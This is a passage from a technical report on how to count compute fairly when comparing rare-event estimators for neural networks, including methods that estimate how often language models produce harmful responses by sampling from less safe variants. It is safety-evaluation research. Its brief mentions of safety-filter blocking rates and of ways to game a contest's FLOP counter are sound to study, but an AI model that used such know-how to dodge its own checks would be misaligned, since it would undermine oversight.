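| The combined method | 1.0 × 10^6 | 5.3 × 10^6 | 1.5 × 10^5 |

The combined method used 9% to 34% fewer evaluations than the baseline on all three problems. But Rissanen and colleagues also report that it took longer to run than parallel tempering because it trains a network at every stage, so counting the training time reverses the ranking.

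The reversal has two caveats. The time comparison uses parallel tempering alone, which trains no network, so its baseline is not quite the same as the table's. The test densities are also very quick to evaluate, which makes network training look slow by comparison. Rissanen and colleagues expect training to be worth the time on harder problems, where each evaluation takes longer. The testbed's small models put GA-AMLS at a similar disadvantage.

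### Design effort

QLD has no temperature to sweep, but it still needed tuning, because Wu and Hilton chose its direction by experiment. No method's budget includes the compute they used to try alternatives or the time they spent thinking of them. Other choices, such as ITGIS's batch size and the length of MHIS's burn-in, also required judgment.

A user has good reason to leave this out, because once a design is public, everyone who uses it adds to K, and S/K shrinks towards zero. That reasoning holds only if the design suits the new problem, and GA-AMLS's fitted distribution might not. Parulekar and Liu tested how heavy its tails need to be by counting the targets whose estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. On *hex*, none of the 12 targets failed this badly with 3 degrees of freedom, 1 did with the default of 5, 6 did with 10, and 11 did with a normal distribution. The choice made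 much less difference on the other two distributions they tested. They call the default a tuned compromise and do not claim that it is best everywhere.

Someone applying GA-AMLS to a new model might therefore want to repeat the test. The original took 144 runs because it tried four settings on 12 targets for each of three distributions. At the usual compute per estimate on the 2-layer model, those runs use as many FLOPs as 1.1 billion forward passes, or a quarter of the compute used to find the ground truth for one distribution (computed here). The test also needs targets with known probabilities, which a new model would not come with.

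Design effort can also bias a comparison, since researchers tend to spend more of it on their own methods. In the 2026 comparison, GA-AMLS had a new sweep over several parts of its design, while ITGIS and MHIS kept their 2024 temperatures. QLD, a rival method, also got some attention, since the bug fix improved its score. Both papers held back four distributions for testing, which reduces the risk that a design fits only the distributions used to develop it but doesn't equalize the effort spent on each method.

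There is no agreed way to convert hours of thought into FLOPs, and adding a guess to the budget would hide the problem. Development compute is easier to report. With a log of every development run, including failed designs, readers could calculate S and divide it by their own K.

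## Counting cost when each sample is a generated text

In the testbed, one forward pass shows whether a sample is a hit, because the target is a single output token. Harmful advice, flattery and invented facts are properties of a whole response, so to estimate how often they occur, an evaluator has to let the model write each response one token at a time, often for hundreds of tokens, and then judge it. Papers usually measure savings in number of responses, but one response can take much more compute under one method than under another.

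### The ledger

A full account of such an estimator has five entries:

- **Tokens generated.** Each takes one forward step of the model, if the program stores its attention data for the earlier tokens.
- **Tokens scored.** A model reads a finished text to compute how likely it was to write it. Importance sampling needs this for its weights.
- **Judge calls.** A person, a formula or another model decides whether each text is a hit.
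- **Discarded texts.** These include burn-in, rejected proposals and runs that fail a convergence check.
- **Preparation of any auxiliary model**, including the search for good settings.

Naive Monte Carlo needs only generated tokens and judge calls.

Scoring a token takes about as many FLOPs as generating one, but scoring is often much faster. A model can't generate the 101st token of a response until it has generated the first 100, so generation has to run in sequence. When the model scores a finished text, all the tokens are already known, so it can process every position at once.

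For the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model and GPU from earlier, each generation step reads 14 GB of 16-bit weights from memory. This takes 14 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.7 milliseconds. Generating a 500-token response takes 7 seconds, but scoring it takes only 0.35 seconds because the GPU reads the weights once for all 500 positions (computed here). Generating responses in batches of 20 also reduces the time per response to 0.35 seconds, ignoring the attention data. Each response still takes 7 seconds from start to finish, which matters for methods that can't start one response until they have evaluated the previous one.

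Counting model calls hides the difference between saving time and saving FLOPs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests drafting texts with a small model and using a large model only to score them. Generating N tokens would then take N calls to the small model and one to the large model, instead of N calls to the large one. This could save a lot of time, but the large model would still process all N tokens, so its FLOPs would not fall.

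### Sampling from an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to a fixed query. Harmful responses can be rare for any one query but still occur across many queries. With one deterministic response per query, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. With 10,000 random responses per query, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. That brute-force test takes 3.13 million responses per model (computed here).

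The importance sampler draws responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful text more often, so each weight requires the text's probability under both the original and the altered model. In the reported results, 500 to 1,000 responses per query match the brute-force estimates, a 10- to 20-fold reduction.

That figure counts responses and leaves out scoring. Generation already produces the altered model's probabilities, but computing the original model's probabilities requires running it on the finished text. Each sample then takes as many FLOPs as two naive samples, which reduces the saving in FLOPs to 5 to 10 times. Scoring adds only 5% to the running time of the 7-second response above, so without batching the saving in time stays close to 10 to 20 times (computed here).

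One sampler setting can reduce the extra FLOPs by switching to the original model partway through a response. From that point, the two probabilities are equal and cancel. The original model has to process the opening before it can continue, and the same pass provides the scores. If the switch comes after 50 of 500 tokens, the sample takes 1.1 times as many FLOPs as a naive one (computed here).

Preparing the altered model requires no training. To choose its settings, Angell and colleagues generate responses to 10% of the queries under random settings, then compute how well each candidate setting fits the harmful responses. Each candidate takes one scoring pass per response and no new generation. If the search used 31 queries, and both it and the final estimates used 500 responses per query, the search would add about 10% to the number of responses generated for the final estimates (computed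 here).

The brute-force estimates also limit the comparison. At a probability of 10^-4, 10,000 responses contain one harmful response on average, so the reference value is very rough. Angell and colleagues leave out queries for which brute force found no harmful response. The saving on those queries could be far more than 20-fold, but confirming it would take a much larger reference sample.

### Running two models at every token

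Logit Path Extrapolation, another method from 2026, also uses a second version of the model that gives harmful responses more often. At every token, it blends the logits of the two versions with a weight α that runs from 0 (the less safe version) to 1 (the original). It measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate and extends the line to α = 1. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts, or complete responses, than naive sampling.

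Each blended token takes a forward pass through both models, which are the same size, so blending reduces the number of passes by a factor of at most about 15 (computed here). Both models must run at every token, because choosing the next one requires both sets of logits. On one GPU this also roughly doubles the running time, though a second GPU could avoid most of the delay.

The factor of 30 also comes from an easier task than measuring a probability. The test used prompts on which the model never complied in 100 rollouts, and the task was to separate those on which it complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those on which it never did. An estimator can rank prompts correctly even when its probability estimates are far off.

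Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling at equal numbers of rollouts. Counting FLOPs instead changes this comparison little, since both methods use about two passes per token. Importance sampling runs faster, however, because its second pass is parallel. The importance sampler in that test drew directly from the less safe model, without the tuned settings that Angell and colleagues use to reduce variance.

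### The cost of judging

Let J be the cost of judging one response divided by the cost of generating it. A naive sample costs 1 + J, and a sample that needs two passes per token costs 2 + J. If a method needs S times fewer samples, its total cost is lower by a factor of

S × (1 + J) / (2 + J)

The published savings then become (computed here):

| Judge's cost, J | 10 times fewer samples | 20 times fewer | 30 times fewer |
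|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 11 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 14 | 21 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 18 | 28 |

For harmful queries, Angell and colleagues use a judge based on a 2-billion-parameter model, so J is about 0.3 when the model under test has 7 billion parameters. For flattery and invented facts, they run GPT-OSS-120B twice on each response, once to check for the trait and once for coherence. This judge uses about 5 billion parameters per token, so J is about 1.5, not counting the judge's instructions or anything it writes. They argue that judges that use more compute would strengthen the case for their method, and the formula supports this.

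### What one step of a Markov chain costs

Dorman and colleagues study a small model that writes children's stories. They ask, among other questions, how often its 100-token continuations of a prompt are very hard to read. They score each continuation with a formula based on the lengths of its words and sentences, so they need no auxiliary model.

The method is a random walk through texts. At each step, the program cuts the current text at a random point and has the model rewrite everything after the cut. It then computes the new text's score and accepts or rejects the text by a rule that favors extreme scores. Because the model writes the proposed texts, its probabilities cancel in the rule, so the program doesn't need a separate pass to compute them.

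Each step of the random walk generates an average of about 50 tokens and takes one evaluation of the score. Dorman and colleagues match the two methods by tokens. The random walk uses about 8 million steps plus 200,000 ordinary samples, while direct sampling uses 4.2 million texts, so each method generates about 4.2 × 10^8 tokens. The walk's total properly includes burn-in and chains that failed a convergence check, together about a million texts.

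Matching by tokens leaves out the evaluations, and the walk makes about twice as many as direct sampling. The readability formula takes almost no compute, so the omission doesn't matter here. With a language model as judge and J = 1.5, the walk would use about 1.6 times as much compute as direct sampling (computed here). The token count also assumes that the program stores its attention data for the part of the text it keeps. Otherwise each step has to process that part again, which would roughly double the FLOPs.

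A yes-or-no judge would also guide the walk poorly, since its output doesn't indicate which texts are closer to the target. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother proxy that correlates with the property of interest. If the proxy takes little compute, the compute-heavy judge only has to run on texts from the finished walk, and could skip many of those because neighboring texts overlap.

In conference slides, Dorman and colleagues put the improvement over direct sampling at a factor of 10^8. A natural reading is that the walk reaches probabilities 10^8 times smaller with the same number of tokens. An event with probability 2.4 × 10^-7 appears once on average in 4.2 million direct samples, so the walk would reach about 2.4 × 10^-15 (computed here). Doubling the compute per step would hardly affect a gain of this size, but it would halve a gain of 15.

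But the gain applies only to the far tail, because direct sampling already gives plenty of independent examples near the middle of the distribution. Dorman and colleagues also expect the tail estimates to be right only to an order of magnitude, and some changed by nearly their full value between the halfway point and the end of the run.

Methods that generate the same number of tokens can also differ greatly in running time. Dorman and colleagues estimate that producing similar histograms for Google's Gemini would take about one second of its worldwide processing. That is reasonable as a share of tokens, but the experiment used 20 chains of 400,000 steps each, so each chain has to generate about 20 million tokens in sequence. At 100 tokens per second, this takes 2.3 days (computed here), however many processors are available. Direct sampling could generate its 4.2 million texts in parallel.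 Using more, shorter chains would reduce the running time, but Dorman and colleagues found that longer chains would probably reduce the error more.

### When samples differ in size

Counting samples is especially misleading when the rare event is itself a long response. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts from a specified random distribution make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. Its method, RareTrap, raises a threshold in stages, as GA-AMLS does. It starts with up to 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the longest responses. It then makes 900 small changes to those prompts, rejects any change that produces too short a response, and repeats.

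Eshra and colleagues count evaluations of the model under test, and their runs use between 200 and 3,700. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 3,700 evaluations gave an estimate of 3.35 × 10^-4. Naive sampling with the same number of evaluations would yield 1.2 hits on average.

But the later evaluations generate much longer responses. The thresholds in this run were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens, which implies that responses to random prompts average at most about 1,040 tokens. If RareTrap accepted at least half its proposals, the whole run took between 7 and 30 million tokens, while 3,700 random prompts would take at most 3.8 million. With as many tokens as RareTrap, naive sampling would produce roughly 2 to 10 hits on average (computed here). RareTrap may still be more accurate, but its advantage is smaller than a comparison by number of evaluations suggests.

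Eshra and colleagues limited their runs on commercial models to four levels because of API cost. A count of evaluations includes prompts that produce no answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, but only about 30% of prompts by the fourth level.

A single sample can also contain several texts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models fail at simple math problems built from templates. Their sampler learns which names and numbers in a template tend to cause failures, draws those more often, and reweights the results. For each problem, the model writes up to 24 solutions and the majority answer counts. They count these solutions together as one inference, so a million inferences with 16 solutions each produce 16 million texts.

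The headline result is that the method uses 156 times fewer inferences than uniform sampling. Both methods generate the same number of solutions per problem, so counting texts instead of inferences would not change the ratio. Kim and colleagues also count the samples used for learning.

The ratio has other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues calculate each saving from the best combinations of sample sizes, which a user would have to guess in advance. The saving of 156 is also far above the median of 2.8 for the 52 combinations of model, template and number of solutions they report at the same setting, and only six of those savings are above 10. The 156 falls to 85 and 83 at the two other settings they tried.

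Uniform sampling is also a weak baseline here because each template has only about 100,000 problems. In one typical case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fails on 0.0614% of problems, and the learned sampler estimates this rate with a relative error of about 1%. Uniform sampling would need about 16 million inferences to reach that error, and the learned sampler about 1 million (computed here). A million inferences would be enough to run every problem ten times. This would remove the error from choosing problems at random, which is most of the error if the same problems keep failing. The learned sampler would be more useful on a set of problems too large to run in full.

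### When samples are the right unit

Counting samples works well if the methods do nearly the same work per sample, as in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. It also works when judging the responses is most of the cost. If an expert spends ten minutes reading each response, the cost of a second pass through the model is negligible, and a method that needs 20 times fewer responses cuts the total cost almost 20-fold.

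Doubling the passes through the model under test also adds little to the total compute when that model does only a small part of the work. For example, a sample might be a whole red-teaming exercise in which other models write the attacks, play the user and run tools over many turns.

Access to the model can matter more than any of these compute requirements. If a provider limits the number of requests, an outside evaluator has good reason to count requests, even when some responses are much longer than others. That evaluator can't use Angell and colleagues' sampler, because it requires the model's weights. RareTrap requires only prompts and responses. Dorman and colleagues' random walk can also work without the weights, but only through an API that can continue a partly written response.

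## Matching sampling against methods that draw no samples

The estimators described so far all run a model on inputs or texts, so their compute can be measured in model calls. A method that computes its estimate directly from the weights makes no calls, so this measure would put its compute at zero and favor it in every comparison. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC (2026) developed such a method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* and compared it with sampling at equal FLOPs.

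The method works on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are much simpler than transformers. An MLP multiplies a vector of numbers by a weight matrix, replaces every negative result with zero (ReLU), and repeats. Its width n is the number of values in each layer, and its depth L is the number of hidden layers. The weights are random, not trained, and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs.

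### What passes from layer to layer

The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics: the first-order ones are means, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The user chooses a highest order K, and the method then does the following:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and the rest are 0.
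2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. If the means are μ and the covariances Σ, the new ones are Wμ and WΣWᵀ. Higher orders follow the same pattern.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat each value as roughly normal, and use standard integrals to find its mean and variance once negatives become zero. Approximate the relations between different values with the first few terms of a series.
4. Repeat for each layer, and report the means at the output.

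For example, if a value in the first layer has mean 0 and variance 2, the integral gives its mean after ReLU as 0.56 without sampling.

The method suits wide networks because each value in them is the sum of many small random contributions, which makes it nearly normal. Wu and colleagues find that the mean squared error falls with width n roughly as 1/n^K. For a fixed depth, they prove that their best version reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires ε² to be at most about 1/n² and covers networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLU. The method's error grows with depth L roughly as L^K, while sampling's error doesn't.

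### How the FLOPs are matched

Naive Monte Carlo with N samples has a mean squared error equal to the variance of one output divided by N. Wu and colleagues divide every error by that variance, so sampling has a normalized error of exactly 1/N and doesn't need to be run at each budget. If propagation takes F FLOPs and a forward pass takes f, sampling can draw F/f samples with the same compute, which gives it a normalized error of f/F.

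At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, a forward pass takes about 6.6 × 10^5 FLOPs. A budget of 10^10 FLOPs would allow about 15,000 samples, and propagation would be more accurate than sampling at that budget if its normalized error were below 6.6 × 10^-5 (computed here).

The FLOP count for propagation is partly measured and partly theoretical. Wu and colleagues ran their code under PyTorch's FLOP counter, which they extended to count elementwise additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. They then fitted a polynomial in n and L to the counts from a few small networks and checked that it exactly matched the counts from others.

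Wu and colleagues also left out of their count some arithmetic that the program performs. Cumulants are symmetric (the covariance of A with B equals that of B with A, for example), but the program computes the duplicates too. They counted only the operations that optimized code would need, though they did not write that code. In the matrix multiplication step for the full set of third-order cumulants, the count is therefore 7/18 of the actual number of operations for wide networks. For the fourth order it is 5/32, so the program does 6.4 times as much arithmetic in that step as they counted (computed here).

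The FLOP count leaves out memory traffic and Python overhead. Wu and colleagues say in the main text that matrix multiplications account for almost all the FLOPs, but in an appendix they say that a large portion are operations on individual entries, which GPUs usually run less efficiently. When timed on B200 GPUs, propagation still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse in seconds than in FLOPs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says propagation often loses to sampling when compared by running time. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

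### Results at equal FLOPs

The main experiments used widths up to 256, depths from 2 to 12 and orders from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each configuration. The reference values came from 2^34 samples. At width 256, the better versions compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Result at equal FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
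| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Using evenly spread inputs instead of independent ones improved the sampling baseline by a factor of 1 to 10, which would remove only part of propagation's lead at shallow depths. Propagation did poorly in narrow networks, where raising K could increase the error.

Lower orders still do well at 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model*, part of the documentation for a contest on this problem, lists the error and FLOPs of two simple versions at width 256. The sampling columns are computed here, using a variance of about 0.17 per sample:

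| Method | FLOPs | Mean squared error | Samples for the same FLOPs | Sampling's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation, K = 1 | 2.7 × 10^6 | 7.5 × 10^-4 | 2.6 | 6.6 × 10^-2 |
| Covariance propagation, K = 2 | 4.04 × 10^8 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 385 | 4.4 × 10^-4 |

Sampling's error here is about 12 times that of covariance propagation. Under the formula that Wu and colleagues give for their own K = 2 program, covariance propagation would take about 9.5 × 10^8 FLOPs, more than twice the contest's figure. Matching that budget would give sampling more than twice as many samples and reduce the error ratio to about 5 (this report's calculation).

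### Rare events

To test low probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network of width 256 and 4 hidden layers with a step function that outputs 1 for values above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They used third-order propagation, which used about as many FLOPs as drawing 5,695 samples.

Propagation's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10^-6. At that probability, naive Monte Carlo with 5,695 samples would have a relative error of about 1,000% and would need about 6.3 million samples to reach 30% (computed here). Propagation outperformed every baseline until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

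The 30% figure is the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared probability, for groups of events whose probabilities span a factor of ten, so it depends mostly on the more probable events in each group. ARC's summary says that the method "sometimes" achieves this accuracy.

The published formula doesn't give the reported equivalent of 5,695 samples. Its leading terms for this version, 30n³L² + 39n³L, equal the FLOPs needed for 12,000 to 20,000 samples, depending on whether the threshold layer counts towards L (computed here). The reported figure could still be right, because the formula omits smaller terms and the last layer may need less work than the others. Even with 20,000 samples, naive sampling would have a relative error of about 530%, so the conclusion is the same with either figure.

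Stronger baselines could matter more. Wu and colleagues also tried a sampling baseline similar to GLD. Adding the third cumulant improved this baseline, but propagation was still better. They did not test importance sampling or QLD.

### The same method at greater depth

ARC opened the problem to outsiders through a contest run with AIcrowd, a competition platform. Entrants receive the weights of random MLPs and a FLOP budget for each. The Phase 1 networks were 256 wide and 32 deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

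*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by the contestant skibidi toilet (2026), gives figures for both approaches. Cumulant propagation had an error of 7.2 × 10^-6 and used 3.04 times the budget. A sampler with carefully placed inputs had an error of 2.6 × 10^-7 and used 41% of the budget. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by another contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), gives a variance of about 0.0405 per sample for plain sampling. With the FLOPs that propagation used, plain sampling would therefore have an error of about 2.1 × 10^-7, or 35 times less than propagation (computed here).

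For Phase 2, the organizers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduces the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the 4-layer networks where Wu and colleagues found a lead of 10 to 100 times. A reader who sees only one of these settings could therefore get the wrong general ranking of the methods.

The contest also shows how hard it is to keep a FLOP count fair. In Phase 1, each second of work outside the official counter counted as 10^11 FLOPs, so less than three seconds used up the whole budget. Phase 2 bans such work. The counter also counted 64-bit operations double, and the first contestant reports that avoiding them halved the score, where lower is better. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* warns that entrants could cheat by altering the counter's stored totals.

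Neither phase counts computation done before submission toward the budget. Entrants may include precomputed files, which can't contain the answers because the final evaluation uses new networks. The compute used to gain such prior knowledge matters much more for trained networks.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out a broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. If sampling runs a model 1/ε² times, its expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the model's output. The principle holds that, for every ε, a mechanistic estimator can achieve an error at least as low in time at most proportional to the time those runs take. The estimator may need advice, which is a description of the network's structure at most about as long as the network's parameters.

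"Proportional" allows for a constant factor. An estimator that took 50 times as long as sampling at every budget would still satisfy the principle, so even proving it would not show which method is faster in practice.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal account, explains it as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. A mechanistic estimator may still run the model, even on randomly chosen inputs, but its estimate can't depend on those inputs being representative.

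Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits, but its output depends on only 10 of them and has no further pattern. Advice can identify those 10 bits, but the estimator still has to check their 1,024 combinations. If it has time to check only 512, its squared error is of the same order as sampling's. If it has time to check all 1,024, its answer is exact, while sampling still has some error. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general, though it expects to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

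Random MLPs need no advice, so the 2026 results don't test whether advice works. In a trained network, particular higher-order cumulants may become important, and ARC suspects that advice could identify which ones to track. According to the personal account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind.

### Who pays for the advice

The main version of the principle requires only that suitable advice exists. It limits the length of the advice, but it neither limits nor counts the compute needed to find it. In the "train and explain" version, a second algorithm runs alongside the network's training and produces the advice. Its running time can be at most proportional to the training time, and the developer spends this compute only once. In both versions, only the estimator's own running time has to match that of sampling.

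In the earlier formula S/K + c, the advice is S and the estimator's running time is c. Take the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model with 29-token inputs, and suppose its developer trained it on 140 billion tokens. Training then takes as many FLOPs as about 1.4 × 10^10 forward passes, and suppose that finding the advice takes the same. Suppose also that each estimate takes 65,536 forward-equivalents and that sampling needs 1,000 times as many for equal accuracy. The advised method's total cost compares with sampling's as follows (computed here):

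| Queries | Advice free | Advice charged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 times lower | 221 times higher |
| A million, each needing new samples | 1,000 times lower | 819 times lower |
| A million, all sharing one set of samples | 1,000 times higher | 1,220 times higher |

When the compute spent on advice is counted, the advised method breaks even with sampling at about 222 queries if each query needs new samples. In the last row, it loses to sampling even when that compute is not counted, because it repeats its work for every query while sampling does not. An advised method that produced many estimates in one run, as cumulant propagation does for all the outputs of a layer, could avoid this repetition.

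Because advice can be reused, there is good reason not to count the compute used to produce it toward each estimate. ARC hopes to train models against these estimates, which would require a new estimate at every training step, with the advice changing slightly each time. The compute used to produce the advice would then be part of the training compute. ARC calls doubling the training compute "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

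ARC also studies estimators that are given advice, meaning a description of the network's structure. Such a description might be enough to match sampling but still be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network, finding its structure from the finished weights could be hopeless even though a short description existed. This is one reason ARC wants to watch training.

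### Advice that contains the answer

Advice that doesn't count toward the compute budget could contain the probability being estimated. ARC raises this objection and changes the principle to prevent it. The model now takes a second input, called the context, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over random contexts. The advice can't depend on which context is drawn, and a 100-bit context has far too many possible values for the advice to list an answer for each.

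Limiting the length of the advice works only if the number of possible questions is very large. In the language model testbed, a table of 4-byte probabilities for all 48,262 tokens on all eight input distributions takes about 1.5 MB (computed here), far less than the models' parameters. A length limit alone would therefore not stop the advice from containing every answer in that benchmark.

Counting the compute used to produce the advice helps, but sampling should then get the same one-time budget. In the example above, that budget would be enough for 1.4 × 10^10 random inputs, over three times as many as were used to estimate the testbed's ground truth for each model and distribution.

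ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check that its advice is true. A training process might try many sets of weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm could report the high average but couldn't give a short proof of it. ARC considers a version with checkable advice, which would multiply the estimator's time limit by the number of parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that factor would be 7 billion, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

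## Testing whether a ranking survives a change of convention

Every counting choice so far either multiplies a method's compute per sample or adds a one-time amount of compute. A ranking survives such a change if the best method's lead in accuracy is large enough to offset it. One number per method is enough to check this for unbiased methods, but a biased method needs a second number because more compute doesn't remove its bias.

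### Variance times cost

Suppose each sample costs c units of compute and has variance s². A budget of C units buys C/c samples, and their average has variance

s² × c / C

Since C is the same for both methods, the method with the smaller s²c ranks higher at every budget. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators* (Glynn and Whitt, 1992) supports this rule with a limit theorem for large budgets and credits it to Hammersley and Handscomb, who proposed it in 1964.

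For naive Monte Carlo, c is one forward pass and s² is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p for a rare target. A sampler that uses c forward-equivalents per input therefore beats naive Monte Carlo only if it cuts the variance per input by more than a factor of c. For ITGIS, c is 2 when b = 1 and 3 when b = 2.

Measuring error relative to p often helps. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) multiplies the squared relative error by the total computing time, which gives a figure that doesn't depend on the number of samples. For naive Monte Carlo, this figure is about 1/p forward passes.

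A good importance sampler can have far lower variance than naive sampling. Suppose its inputs produce the target 1% of the time and every hit has the same weight. Its relative variance per input is then 99, compared with 10^7 for naive sampling at p = 10^-7. This is a reduction of about 100,000-fold (computed here), so counting each input as 1, 3 or 9 forward-equivalents makes little difference.

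Compute per sample matters more when the event is common or the two methods perform similarly. When Re and colleagues estimated how many times a phrase occurs per text, their phrase-counting method typically needed about 0.8% of naive Monte Carlo's compute to reach the same variance. But for phrases that occur one to ten times per text, the median was 124%. Since the method uses at least twice as much compute per text, its variance per text was at most 62% of naive Monte Carlo's for at least half of those phrases (computed here). For these common phrases, the method tends to do better than naive Monte Carlo when both use the same number of texts, but worse when both use the same compute.

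A method with higher variance can also be the more efficient one if its samples take little enough compute. *Improving Monte Carlo Efficiency by Increasing Variance* compares independent samples with the steps of a random walk. The walk's estimates vary more, but under conditions that the paper derives, each step takes so much less compute than an independent sample that the walk is more efficient.

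Measuring s² requires care with both of the testbed's importance samplers, MHIS and ITGIS. Successive MHIS inputs differ by at most one token, so they carry less information than independent ones. The simplest remedy is to repeat the whole run several times and multiply the variance of the final estimates by the compute used in one run, including burn-in. If ITGIS never finds the target, all its estimates are zero and so is their measured variance, so a failed run would look perfect. Where reference probabilities exist, it is safer to measure the squared error against them.

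### Adding bias

The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Let method A have a bias β that stays the same at every budget, and let method B be unbiased. At compute C, their errors are

A: β² + s_A² c_A / C

B: s_B² c_B / C

Setting these equal gives the budget at which the two methods cross:

C* = (s_B² c_B − s_A² c_A) / β²

Method A wins at budgets below C* because B is still too noisy, and B wins at larger budgets because A's bias remains. If C* is negative, B wins at every budget.

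In this invented example, the budget is 65,536 forward-equivalents and all errors are relative to the true probability. Method A has a bias of 50% (β² = 0.25) and a variance of 1,000 per input, and it uses 1 forward-equivalent per input. Its squared error at this budget is 0.27. Method B is a sampler that uses 1 or 3 forward-equivalents per input, depending on whether the count includes a backward pass at b = 2.

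| B's variance per input | B's cost per input | C* | B's squared error | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 36,000 | 0.15 | B |
| 10,000 | 3 | 116,000 | 0.46 | A |
| 4,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 0.06 | B |
| 4,000 | 3 | 44,000 | 0.18 | B |

Tripling the cost triples B's error in both cases. C* moves past the budget and the winner changes with the noisier sampler, but C* stays below the budget and B still wins with the more precise one.

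The same equation gives the highest compute per input at which B still wins, (β²C + s_A² c_A) / s_B². This is 1.7 for the noisier sampler and 4.3 for the other (computed here). At both plausible values of b, the noisier sampler loses and the other wins, so neither result depends on which value is right.

One can also fix the accuracy and compare the compute needed to reach it, as *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (2024) does. To reach a squared error of ε², B needs s_B² c_B / ε² units of compute. A needs s_A² c_A / (ε² − β²), and can't reach that error if ε is smaller than its bias, β. In the example, no budget or change of unit would bring A's relative error below 50%.

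An estimator's bias can shrink as its budget grows. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* searches for a model's most probable continuations and adds up their probabilities, so its estimate is never too high. The search is efficient because a probable continuation consists mostly of the most likely token at each step. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less, because 0.5^10 is below 0.001. On a small budget, the method tends to find more of the total probability than naive sampling does. A wider search can find still more, so treating the bias as fixed would underrate the method at large budgets.

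Multiplying error by compute can mislead when one method is biased. In the Alignment Research Center's contest on random MLPs, an entry's score is its mean squared error times the fraction of the FLOP budget it uses, with a minimum fraction of 0.1 (AIcrowd's *problem setup*). An unbiased sampler gets the same score whether it uses 10% of the budget or all of it, because its mean squared error is inversely proportional to its compute. A method whose error is mostly bias can score almost ten times better by stopping at 10%. With an error of 3 × 10^-6 at 10% of the budget, it would beat a sampler with an error of 10^-6 at the full budget, even though its error is three times as large (computed here).

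### QLD's plateau

The testbed averages Itakura–Saito losses over many targets, so the crossing formula doesn't apply exactly to its scores. The reasoning behind the formula still applies, because QLD has an error that more samples can't remove.

Wu and Hilton also describe a source of error that more samples do fix. QLD works best when both parts of the split activation contribute equally to producing the target. In that case it needs about p^-1/2 samples to reliably get a positive estimate, or 32,000 for a target with probability p = 10^-9. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, it needs about p^-5/9 samples, or 100,000, which is more than the published budget.

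QLD leveled off behind the importance samplers even with far more than 2^16 samples. Giving it more compute therefore can't reverse the published order, which could flip only if the importance samplers were given less.

How much accuracy they can afford to lose depends on the model. The table shows the share of each sampler's lead over the best constant guess that it could lose before QLD, at its published loss, caught up (computed here):

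| Model | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1-layer | 29% | 16% |
| 2-layer | 44% | 47% |
| 4-layer | 34% | 60% |

With a budget of 2^16 forward-equivalents, ITGIS would keep a half or a third of its inputs, and MHIS would keep a third or fewer. Nobody has published losses at those sample sizes. MHIS on the 1-layer model looks the most likely to lose its lead, since that lead is the smallest and it would also need a shorter burn-in.

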